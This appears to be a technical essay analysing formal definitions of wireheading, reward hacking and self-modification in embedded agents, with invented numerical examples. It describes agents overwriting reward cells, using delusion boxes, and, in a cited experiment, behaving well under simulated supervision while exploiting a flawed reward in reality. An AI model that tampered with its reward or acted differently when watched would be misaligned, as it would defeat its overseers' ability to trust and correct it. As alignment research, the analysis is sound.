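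**Equal sets.** If tampering yields only 0.5, the robot works, and it seems right that there is no difference under the definitions. The case is harder if work itself overwrites the signal, for example because the brush motor disturbs the reward circuit and pushes the signal to 1. The partially embedded robot then works, just as the dualistic one does. This contradicts Majha and colleagues' remark that an agent which acts on non-state nodes is wireheading and necessarily has a different policy. It is less clear whether the definition fails to cover a case of wireheading, because the robot still cleans the floor.

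One could look at the act instead of comparing policies. Under Everitt and Hutter's definition of direct wireheading, an agent wireheads when it deludes itself to score well on a utility function. This approach needs a model that represents self-delusion as a separate ability, and a brush motor that cleans and corrupts at the same time doesn't fit such a model easily.

Whether the reward functions in this house are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition depends on the set of policies. If the rewards without the arrows are the intended ones, both reward functions rank work above idling and idling above the third command, so they are unhackable on these three policies. They become hackable if the robot may also work with probability 0.22 and otherwise issue the third command, because this mixture has a higher observed reward than idling (0.22 against 0.2) but a lower intended reward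 (0.176 against 0.2).

Skalse and colleagues prove quite generally that whether two reward functions are hackable depends on the set of policies considered. On the set of all stationary policies, including random ones, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. On any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable pairs of non-trivial reward functions rank the policies differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for one of the reward functions. In the base case, the rewards are unhackable on {work, idle} but hackable on {work, tamper}. Skalse and colleagues name the set in their definition, whereas readers of Definition 4 have to infer what the set contains.

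In the last row, the robot's camera software mistakes some dirt for clean floor, and the step is long enough for the robot to fix the software and then clean. With the arrow to the observation function, the repair leads to a cleaner house and a reward of 0.9. Without the arrow, the robot wastes time on an update that changes nothing and gets 0.7. The sets are disjoint, as in the base case.

Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may wrongly include "a few desirable cases" in which the agent corrects human mistakes. The example suggests that there are more than a few such cases. The definition uses only the relation between the two policy sets, which is the same whether the third command forges the reward or fixes the camera. It will therefore classify any helpful change to a non-state node as wireheading if the change yields more reward than ordinary work.

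The numbers also support their doubt that an agent would correct its own reward function. Suppose the robot can replace a faulty reward program with the correct one, which would earn it 0.9, or with one that always returns 1. If it maximises its future reward signals, it will choose the second, because correcting the program is optimal only if no other available edit would earn more.

### The problem with "each non-simple environment"

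Each of these results concerns a single environment, but Definition 4 requires the sets to differ in every non-simple environment. The house where overwriting the cell yields 0.5 is non-simple, and its sets are equal. If the robot may work in either this house or the base case, it does not count as wirehead-vulnerable, even though it tampers whenever overwriting yields 1.

Majha and colleagues provide a possible counterexample. One of their figures shows a run of the simulator in a gridworld with no opportunity to wirehead, next to a run in which the agent wireheads. If the first gridworld counts, the agent in the second is not wirehead-vulnerable. They could reply that an agent without a blue tile to step on is dualistic, so this gridworld is irrelevant to partially embedded agents. But that reply doesn't apply to the house where overwriting yields 0.5, because the robot there can change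 its reward signal but has no reason to.

Environments like this are easy to construct. Metoyer calculated the optimal policy in a small version of the key-and-door task, in which the agent's internal needs grow by either 1/160 or 1/40 per step. Pressing the button that resets the needs gained only 0.012 over the best route without it at the slower rate, and 0.048 at the faster one. With a penalty above 0.0114 per press at the slower rate, or 0.035 at the faster one, the optimal policy no longer included pressing the button, even though the button still reset the needs. Under Definition 4, adding one environment with such a penalty would mean that the agent is not wirehead-vulnerable in any environment in the set.

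The definition fails in the opposite way when the class has too few environments. If the class contains only heaven and hell, neither is non-simple, so every partially embedded agent counts as strongly wirehead-vulnerable. More generally, adding an environment to the class can remove this label from an agent but never add it. This is backwards, because more opportunities to tamper should not make a robot less vulnerable.

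A similar problem affects an older definition. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class includes all computable environments. For policy B to beat policy A in this sense, the two must choose different actions at some history. One can then construct an environment that leads to this history and gives reward 1 forever after A's action, but 0 forever after any other. B does worse there, so it does not beat A. This argument works for any policy A, however bad. Similarly, under Definition 4, a specially constructed environment where tampering yields too little reward means that no agent counts as wireheading.

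Majha and colleagues wanted their definition to hold for "any and all environments upon which the agent can act". A reasonable interpretation is that the definition should give an answer in every environment. Definition 4 instead requires the answer to be "yes" in all of them. It also excludes simple environments, so it doesn't cover every environment under either interpretation. Skalse and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining hackability relative to one environment at a time. They add that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen, which fits the usual meaning of "vulnerable".

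### Two possible repairs

One could call a partially embedded agent wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q) in at least one environment. The robot then counts as vulnerable despite the house where tampering yields 0.5, because the base case is enough. A class that contains only heaven and hell no longer makes every agent vulnerable. The non-simple condition also becomes unnecessary, because if both sets contain every policy, they are equal and the environment doesn't count anyway. Without the condition, the house where every honest command yields 0.5 counts as evidence of vulnerability, as it probably should.

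If the class contains all environments, almost every partially embedded agent becomes vulnerable, because for any robot that can reach its reward cell, there is some possible house where overwriting the cell yields the most reward. Calling an agent vulnerable then adds little to saying that it is partially embedded. The label would be more informative for a specified class, such as the houses where a company plans to sell the robot, but someone has to choose and defend that class. The repair also does not solve the camera problem, since a robot that can only modify itself by fixing its software would still be wirehead-vulnerable.

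The version "for each environment that offers profitable tampering" keeps the word "each" but excludes environments where the robot has nothing to gain from tampering. It needs a definition of profitable tampering, and one natural definition is that the best reachable policy that uses an unintended arrow has a higher value than the best policy that uses none. This definition excludes the house where tampering yields 0.5 and keeps the base case.

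But the house with the noisy brush motor is also still included. Working there earns a reward of 1 through the unintended arrow, while the best command that avoids the arrow earns 0.2. The two policy sets are equal, so this one house would again clear the robot of wireheading in every house. Repairing the camera also counts as profitable tampering, since it uses an unintended arrow and raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9.

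One could exclude the brush motor by requiring tampering to be separate from work. Africa and Ting assume a separate manipulating action that always earns the maximum, so every optimal policy in their model manipulates. If this action would earn less than honest work once the unintended arrows are removed, it is not optimal for the dualistic agent, and in the one-step case the two policy sets are always disjoint.

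The definition is now circular. The remaining environments are the ones where tampering is optimal, so every optimal agent meets the definition's condition in all of them. The difficult part is deciding which actions count as tampering, and the modeller does this when selecting the environments. Majha and colleagues intended to do it by comparing policies.

The repair is more useful if the policy sets describe what particular agents do instead of what would be optimal. Majha and colleagues' stronger planners would then count as vulnerable, but not their weaker ones, which sometimes missed the blue tile. The label would be informative again because it would reflect a difference in the agents' abilities.

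Metoyer's results show how far a comparison of trained policies can diverge from a comparison of optimal policies. With a charge of 0.01 per press at the slower growth rate, slightly below the point where pressing stops being worthwhile in the small version of the task, trained agents solved the full task in 3 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 when the tampering action was removed. Comparing trained policies would detect this failure, while comparing optimal policies would instead flag an agent that presses the button once or twice and then reaches the goal. When Metoyer raised the charge to 0.1, the trained agents solved the task in every run.

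## Which policies dualistic and embedded agents can follow

So far, both robots in these comparisons have carried out whatever their policies select, and those policies have stayed the same to the end. An embedded robot may not be able to do this, because its processor may be too small for the policy, a supervisor may override its motors, or a leaking pipe may change its program halfway through the job. Each of these changes which policies the robot can follow, and none of them need involve the reward.

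### Unlimited policies and limited machines

A dualistic agent can follow any policy at all. The probability of a history is then a product with one pair of factors for each step i:

P(ae_(1:t)) = ∏_i π(a_i | ae_<i) · ν(e_i | ae_<i a_i)

The policy π supplies the actions and the environment ν supplies the percepts, and nothing in ν can replace π.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that even Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps revising its estimate of what each action is worth, follows one policy throughout. Its action in a given room changes over time, but the history determines that change.

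The set of all policies is large, even for a simple agent. Suppose a robot has two actions, 0 and 1, and its percept always copies its action. Over three steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies, although these produce only eight different action sequences. If the interaction never ends, most policies are uncomputable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that with two actions and no percepts, a deterministic policy is an infinite binary sequence, and almost all such sequences are uncomputable.

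Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995, considers only the policies that a particular machine can run, a limit that AIXI does not have. In Orseau and Ring's restatement (*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, 2012), an architecture M determines a set of policies Π^M. At each step the machine runs the policy for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds. If no action is ready, the machine outputs a default action and continues the computation at the next step. The bounded-optimal policy is the member of Π^M that maximises Σ_q p(q) u(h(π, q)), where p(q) is the probability of environment q, h(π, q) is the history that π produces there, and u is the utility of that history.

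A robot with 20 bits for its program and memory can start in about a million ways, so it has at most that many deterministic policies. The two-action robot above already has 2^31, or about two billion, policies over five steps.

Such limits make environments non-simple even if the sets contain every policy an agent could follow, because Π^M is smaller than Π(q). This doesn't help Definition 4 much. If the dualistic and embedded robots run on the same machine, their policy sets are equal. If the embedded robot can plug in a memory module that it finds in a drawer, its set grows, and the difference counts towards wirehead vulnerability even though the robot has only added memory.

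### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues let the robot replace its own policy. Each action is a pair, a_t = (ǎ_t, p_(t+1)). The world action ǎ_t affects the environment as usual, and p_(t+1) names the policy that will choose the next action. A function ι maps names to policies, much as an interpreter turns program text into behaviour.

Actions must refer to policies by name because they cannot contain every possible policy. Policies are functions from histories to actions, and there are always more of these functions than there are actions. Some policies therefore have no name, and the robot cannot switch to them.

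The model also assumes **modification independence**: the agent's beliefs about percepts and its utility function depend only on past world actions and percepts, not on which policies the agent installed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it excludes ordinary situations, such as a mechanic reading the robot's code every evening and paying a bonus for tidy programming, or a new program draining the battery faster.

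Under this assumption, self-modification produces no new behaviour. Suppose the robot sweeps once and, in the same step, installs a program that always rests. A dualistic robot with the policy "sweep first, then rest" would produce the same world history. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove this in general by constructing an "associated world policy" for every self-modifying policy. The two policies induce the same probabilities over world histories. They also have the same value, as long as that value takes into account how modifications change later actions.

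The robot's choice depends on how it evaluates its plans. The paper compares three value functions, which differ in whose utility function and whose predicted future actions they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work yields a utility of 0.8 per step, idling yields 0.2, and the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. While working, the robot can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its later self is then indifferent to what happens, and we can suppose that it idles.

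| Value function | Utility function used for the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 8 | 2.6 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its utility function. The ignorant robot expects to keep working whether or not it replaces the function, so it may replace it by accident and end up with the 2.6 that the realistic robot predicted. The realistic robot keeps its original function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if the realistic robot's initial policy is optimal, every policy it actually switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function.

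They don't call the hedonistic change wireheading, a term they reserve for subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment. Majha and colleagues do apply the term to an agent that rewrites its reward function to return the maximum, which is nearly the same act. Like simulation optimisation, realistic evaluation protects the goal but not the evidence. In the paper's example, a chess program of this type would not use a bug to set its own utility to 1, but it might alter the chessboard program so that it appears to win.

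### Chosen actions and executed actions

A robot can fail to carry out its policy even when the policy hasn't changed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP with a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The function can represent how a supervisor, a worn motor or damage that the agent has done to itself changes its actions.

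Suppose a supervisor blocks the command "tamper" and rescales the other probabilities. A robot that would work with probability 0.5, idle with 0.3 and tamper with 0.2 then works with probability 0.625 and idles with 0.375. The robot can adopt any virtual policy, but no empirical policy includes tampering. Whether its policy set equals Π(q) therefore depends on which kind of policy the modeller includes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) separates the two in the causal graph. The decision D_t affects the next state only through X_t, the possibly overridden decision, and the agent doesn't observe the override when it decides.

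The modeller can sometimes restore a dualistic model by recording the action before the override and treating the override as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends on the policy solely through its choice in the current state. A supervisor who bases the override on what the robot would do in other states violates this condition.

Their main experiment has such a supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulation and reality, and the environment sends it to the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task yields 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward yields 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real episode with a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy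 in all 100 training runs. The averages in the last column follow from these rewards, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would average 1.8. The evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with a high total reward, found policies that prevent the abort by behaving well in simulation. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal without the supervisor, as Langlois and Everitt prove for every function P_A, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates with the action its policy would choose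 next, and it also ignores the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa updates with the action actually taken, so it accounts for future overrides but not the one it is about to trigger.

Adding the supervisor would change the evolution strategy's virtual policy but not Q-learning's. Executed behaviour would change for Q-learning too, because it keeps getting aborted. Neither difference is evidence of wireheading, since all these agents exploit a badly designed reward without altering it.

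An algorithm that ignores modifications can fail to avoid harmful ones. In two small gridworlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky and disabled the switch.

### Code inside the environment

Orseau and Ring go further and move the agent's code and memory into the environment. They call the result a space-embedded agent. A separate machine still runs the code, but the environment decides what code the agent will have at the next step. The value of the current code is:

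V(π_t, ao_<t) = Σ_(a_t) π_t(a_t | o'_(t−1)) Σ_(o_t) ρ(o_t | ao_<t a_t) [γ_t u(ao_(1:t)) + V(π_(t+1), ao_(1:t))]

- **π_t** is the agent's code at step t, including its memory.
- **a_t** is a pair ⟨a'_t, π'_(t+1)⟩: an ordinary action and the code that the agent proposes for the next step.
- **o_t** is a pair ⟨o'_t, π_(t+1)⟩: an ordinary observation and the code that the agent will actually have.
- **ao_<t** is the history of these pairs before step t, and **ao_(1:t)** includes step t.
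- **ρ** gives the probability of each o_t, according to the true environment or a model of it.
- **u** is the utility of the history, between 0 and 1, and **γ_t** is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.

The agent proposes the policy π'_(t+1), but unlike in self-modification, the value continues with π_(t+1), which the environment may have changed in any way.

A space-time-embedded agent has no separate machine either, because the environment also computes its code. Orseau and Ring compare this to a Turing machine with one tape that holds the agent, which the machine uses like any other working memory. The action and observation symbols disappear:

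V(π_<t) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_(1:t)) + V(π_(1:t))]

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, π_<t is the sequence of earlier contents, and π_(1:t) is the sequence up to and including step t. The probability ρ(π_t | π_<t) covers everything that happens between steps, including the agent's own thinking. The symbols u and γ_t mean the same as before. The optimal agent is the initial content π_1, of at most l̃ bits, with the highest value, and there is nothing left to choose after that. Orseau and Ring attribute the genuine choice to whatever writes π_1, such as the programmers, who are also part of the environment.

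An environment that contains an agent's code can also react to it. Orseau and Ring describe, for any agent, an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Modification independence rules out such environments.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the space-time model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow AI, hiding the interaction loop makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Hiding the loop is also a problem for the policy-set test, because the model then has no action a_t from which to draw an arrow, so Definition 1 cannot classify the agent.

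### A robot with a one-bit program

An invented example shows how overwriting affects a comparison of policies. A robot's whole program is one bit, and its action at each step equals that bit. The reward equals the action, and the job lasts three equally weighted steps. After the first step, the environment sets the bit to 0, whatever the robot has done.

| Starting bit | Dualistic model: actions and total | Embedded model: actions and total |
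|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 → 3 | 1, 0, 0 → 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0, 0 → 0 |

In the dualistic model nothing can reach the bit, so "always act 1" earns 3. In the embedded model, the value of starting with a 1 is the first reward plus the value of continuing with a 0, which is 1 + 0 = 1. (With Orseau and Ring's weights, which would be 1/3 per step, the totals are 1 and 1/3.)

In the dualistic model, "always act 1" is a function that returns 1 after every history, while in the embedded model it is the content of a memory cell at step one. Because these are different kinds of object, the two policy sets have no members in common, however the robots behave. The same is true of robots with different lists of commands.

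One fix is to compare the histories that the robots produce, or the probability distributions over histories if chance is involved. The associated world policies of Everitt, Filan and colleagues support this approach, because they translate self-modifying policies into ordinary ones without changing the world history. In the example, the one-bit dualistic robot can produce the histories 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, and the embedded robot can produce 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0, so the two sets can at least be compared.

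The repair does not explain why the histories differ. The best dualistic history is 1, 1, 1 and the best embedded one is 1, 0, 0, so the two sets of optimal histories are disjoint. By Majha and colleagues' standard, this would look like strong wireheading, even though the robot only lost its program and never tampered with its reward.

They could object that Definition 1 concerns arrows from the action, while this reset happens whatever the robot does. Strictly, the robot is then dualistic. But it becomes partially embedded if it can also change, say, a camera setting that has no effect on its reward. The reset, not the camera setting, would then make its history differ from that of an AIXI-like agent, whose policy nothing overwrites.

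A fairer test keeps the reset in both models and removes only the arrows suspected of causing the difference. Both robots then produce the same sequence, 1, 0, 0.

It also helps to know whether the embedded robot gets more or less than the dualistic optimum, which is 3 in this example. Suppose each percept depends only on the visible history and the current action, and not on the code or on whatever rewrites it. Then however the environment changes the code, the robot's actions follow some rule from histories to distributions over actions, and an unlimited dualistic robot could have followed that rule from the start. So overwriting alone cannot raise the embedded robot above the dualistic optimum. A robot that gets more than 3 must have done so in some other way, perhaps by tampering or by repairing its camera. Getting less, such as 1 instead of 3, is not in itself a sign of tampering.

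### When a joint distribution contains an environment

A robot that treats its own actions as events in the world can begin with a single probability distribution ν over whole sequences of actions and percepts. To plan, it needs to know how percepts respond to actions. Wyeth and Hutter extract this from the joint distribution with conditional probabilities:

ν(e_t | ae_<t a_t) = ν(ae_<t a_t e_t) / ν(ae_<t a_t)

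Multiplying these terms over all steps gives an environment, written env(ν). The division requires a positive denominator, so every action must have positive probability after every history.

Suppose the robot takes a single step in which it is certain to take action 1, and it gets a reward of 1. This result cannot distinguish an environment that copies the action into the reward from one that always gives a reward of 1. The second and third columns show a robot that takes action 0 in 1% of cases.

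| | Always acts 1 | Acts 0 in 1% of cases, reward copies action | Acts 0 in 1% of cases, reward is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(action 1, reward 1) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(action 0, reward 0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| P(action 0, reward 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| P(reward 1 given action 0) | 0/0 | 0/0.01 = 0 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 |

If the robot never takes action 0, the joint distribution does not determine what would happen if it did. This complicates a theory of wireheading, because a robot that is certain it will never overwrite its memory cell cannot calculate what overwriting would yield. Its model therefore does not distinguish between being unable to tamper and being able to tamper but having no reason to.

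*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, makes the same demand and calls it "grain of uncertainty". They note that it is easy to meet, for example by including one hypothesis in which all actions and percepts are uniformly random. The conditional probability then exists, but it is not necessarily informative. If such a hypothesis gets a weight of 1% in the first column, the probability of reward 1 after action 0 becomes 0.5, because only the random hypothesis allows that action.

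### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter apply the method to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal distribution ξ_U, a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable distributions over sequences, to predict actions and percepts together. It then plans optimally in env(ξ_U). An earlier exposition of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, listed this treatment of actions as an idea to explore. ξ_U satisfies the positivity condition because it gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

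The robot's own actions now affect how much weight it gives each hypothesis about the world. A hypothesis that predicted the actions well gains weight, even if it predicted the percepts badly.

Wyeth and Hutter test this in what they call the simplest possible environment, where the reward always equals the action, as in the one-bit example. The robot sets its own reward directly, as if its gripper were always on the memory cell. They show that, for some infinite action sequence, the probability env(ξ_U) assigns to the reward matching the action at every step up to t goes to 0 as t grows. Under AIXI's usual mixture, that probability stays above a fixed positive number for every action sequence.

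The result follows from a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. For some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before, the predicted probability of the repeated bit does not converge to 1. It falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the predicted probabilities of its bits. If that number were 0.9, the product would fall below 0.1 after 22 such steps.

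This proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions and that the action sequence is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's actions don't come from the distribution it uses for prediction, so little can be guaranteed about them. But they don't show that joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, and it may learn the copying environment well in practice.

Their positive result depends on normalising the universal distribution. This distribution is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence stops. If 0 has probability 0.6 and 1 has 0.3, normalisation divides both by 0.9 and gives 2/3 and 1/3. With normalisation, the predicted probability of the true next percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment of the class that keeps producing percepts, including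 the copying environment. This holds for every action sequence an adversary could choose, whereas the negative result needs only one bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely for environments with randomness, but the problem is open.

### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

The adversary is needed only because the agent is outside its own hypothesis class. Reflective AIXI removes this mismatch by using a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may call the same oracle. Ordinary programs cannot answer all such questions about themselves, because a program could predict its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

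With a reflective oracle, the agent's policy belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so it no longer has to treat its actions as adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can approximate them ever more closely, though it cannot compute how close it is. However, Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

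Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, and keeps a mixture of hypotheses for each. At every step it picks the action with the highest value, assuming its predicted policy will choose all later actions. As it learns to predict its own improvements, this single step of planning can approach full planning.

That requires the mixture of policies to contain Self-AIXI's actual policy, which depends on the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that meets this condition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, criticise the original optimality proof for relying on ad hoc assumptions. They prove, without those assumptions, the weaker guarantee that the agent's value eventually stays within a small ε of the optimum.

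Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and predicts its future return directly. It takes a random action with a small probability τ, so with two actions and τ = 0.02, each action always has a probability of at least 0.01. Because of this exploration, AIQI cannot follow any deterministic policy. This is an advantage here because, according to an earlier proof that Kim and Lee cite, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can come within ε of the optimum in this sense for every ε below 1/4.

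Meulemans and colleagues consider Self-AIXI still decoupled, because its actions change its beliefs only about its policy and its percepts change its beliefs only about the environment. Their embedded Bayesian agents use one mixture over "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates on both, so its own actions can be evidence about the world. For example, an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

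The same reasoning can affect wireheading, as in this invented example. In universe A, the memory cell is exposed, overwriting it yields 1, and the robot overwrites it with probability 0.9. In universe B, the cell is sealed, trying to overwrite it yields 0, and the robot tries with probability 0.1. Working yields 0.8 in both universes, which are equally likely. A decoupled agent expects 0.5 from overwriting, so it chooses to work. An embedded Bayesian agent treats its own choice to overwrite as evidence for universe A, which raises that universe's probability to 0.9. It therefore expects 0.9 from overwriting and tries it. The house and the arrows are the same for both agents, so the difference in behavior comes from how they form beliefs.

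A universe contains its agent as well as the environment, so changing the agent's prior or planning method changes the true universe. Definition 4 compares a dualistic and an embedded agent in the same q, but two different agents cannot share a universe so defined. One can separate out the environment and compare the agents in it, but the separation is complete only if every action has positive probability.

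Even these agents don't all handle overwriting correctly. Meulemans and colleagues' ideal planner, the "embedded best response", ignores its predictions of its own actions when it plans. In the three-step example with the one-bit program, it would assign action 1 a value of 3, even if its model predicts the reset, because it assumes that it will carry out the rest of its plan. The ignorant agent in Everitt, Filan and colleagues' model makes the same mistake. The variant that plans one step ahead uses its self-predictions for all later actions and would get the correct value of 1.

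## Environments with a delusion function between the world and the agent

An agent can wirehead without any change to its program if it can alter its percepts before it receives them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this with a device called a delusion box. Their first agent is based on AIXI and runs outside the environment, so its code can't be overwritten as the robots' code was.

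### How the box works

The box splits the environment in two. An inner environment receives an action a'_t and returns an observation o'_t, as usual. The box then applies a function d_t to this observation, and the agent receives only the result:

a_t = ⟨d_t, a'_t⟩

o_t = d_t(o'_t)

At each step, the agent's action includes both a command a'_t for the inner environment and a function d_t that the box uses to alter the environment's reply. For the cleaning robot, a'_t might be "vacuum under the table", and d_t might be a short program that replaces the reward in every reply with a 1.

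Ring and Orseau assume that the agent doesn't know about this split at first. It has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts, and they assume it has explored enough to become as confident of this as their arguments require. They also assume that the box starts with the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged, so the agent sees the inner environment accurately until it chooses to change the function.

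Finally, the inner environment cannot read the program in the box, so the house can't react to the robot's delusion. The model therefore leaves out an owner who might notice that the reward is stuck at 1 and switch the robot off.

### When a reward maximiser uses the box

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the agent's expected reward per step if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

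If the box exists, the agent can program it to return 1 at every step. Trying to use it is therefore worth at least P × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving the box alone earns r̄ if it exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which comes to at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) = 1 − P(1 − r̄). Using the box is certainly better once

P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which gives P > 1/(2 − r̄).

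A robot that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time P exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For a robot that averages 0.9, that bound rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so a robot that earns more by cleaning has to be more confident before it uses the box.

These are the latest points at which the robot switches, because both estimates favour honesty. Suppose instead that cleaning also earns r̄ in worlds without a box. The threshold then drops to r̄ itself, which is 0.5 or 0.9. If a failed attempt to use the box costs the robot nothing, any P above 0 is enough. (These two variants are not in the paper.)

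The argument also depends on the robot exploring. A robot with Leike and Hutter's contrived prior expects to go to hell if it changes its behaviour, so it may never learn that there is a box.

### Agents that want something other than reward

Ring and Orseau ask the same question about three agents whose utility does not come from a reward signal.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. It will use the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. For example, when faking takes 4 steps and the real task takes 10, it will use the box if P exceeds 2^(4−10), or 1/64. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its observations correctly, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

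The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as possible. A box that returns the agent's own output gives it no information about the inner environment, so the optimal version of this agent does not consistently use the box. This result applies to an agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as "statements" with "arguments" because they don't have complete proofs.

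Ring and Orseau (2011) conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that such agents have very specialised utility functions, whereas people will want agents for many purposes. For example, a robot that only seeks knowledge has no particular reason to clean the floor.

### Survival agents

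Once the box returns 1 forever, the robot can't change its reward. Every later action has the same value, so the robot is in the kind of environment that Definition 3 excludes as simple.

This changes if the robot's code is in the inner environment, where the environment can read and overwrite it. The robot then has something to lose. Ring and Orseau compare this fully modifiable reward maximiser with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically under special conditions:

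- The only code that can replace the original is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box return 0.
- Information about the true reward also reaches the robot through another part of its observation, so it loses no information by overwriting the reward.
- The robot already knows the true environment and acts optimally in it.

An optimal robot makes the box return 1 at every step while its original code is in place. If the simpleton has taken over, the reward is 0. The reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original code is in place.

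The first condition matters because if the environment could replace the code with another program that also sets the box to 1, the robot would get full reward without surviving, and the two agents would have different incentives. Ring and Orseau nevertheless expect the result to hold more broadly. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

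### A delusion function inside the state

In Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, each state s includes a delusion function d_s that acts on the reward. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues the intended reward u*(s), called the inner reward. The agent receives d_s(u*(s)). If the sensor is intact, d_s is the identity function. If the agent has made its sensor always report a win, d_s returns 1 whatever the judge decides. The agent takes only one action and receives one reward in this model.

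The agent doesn't know u*, and it treats the reward as evidence about it. It has two sets of beliefs:

- **B** predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there.
- **C** concerns what the principal wants. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the functions that assign r to state s.

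If the sensor always reports 1, B(1 | s) is 1. But C(1 | s) is still only the probability that the judge would count this position as a win. Everitt and Hutter use this gap to detect tampering. They call an action consistency-preserving if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Their agent may choose only such actions, and among them it picks the one with the highest value:

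V(a) = Σ_(s,r,u) B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

The designer doesn't need to list the ways in which a sequence of movements might subvert a sensor.

### The no-wireheading theorem in a chess game

In the paper's chess example, the agent can move to a neutral position or lose. There are two candidate utility functions, and both assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one assigns −1 to losing and has a prior probability of 2/3. The other assigns +1 to losing and has a prior probability of 1/3.

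The table shows the agent's options. The sign-flipping row is a calculation from the paper's definitions.

| Action | Observed reward according to B | Reward according to C | Allowed? | V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor always reports +1 | +1 | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | No | 1 |
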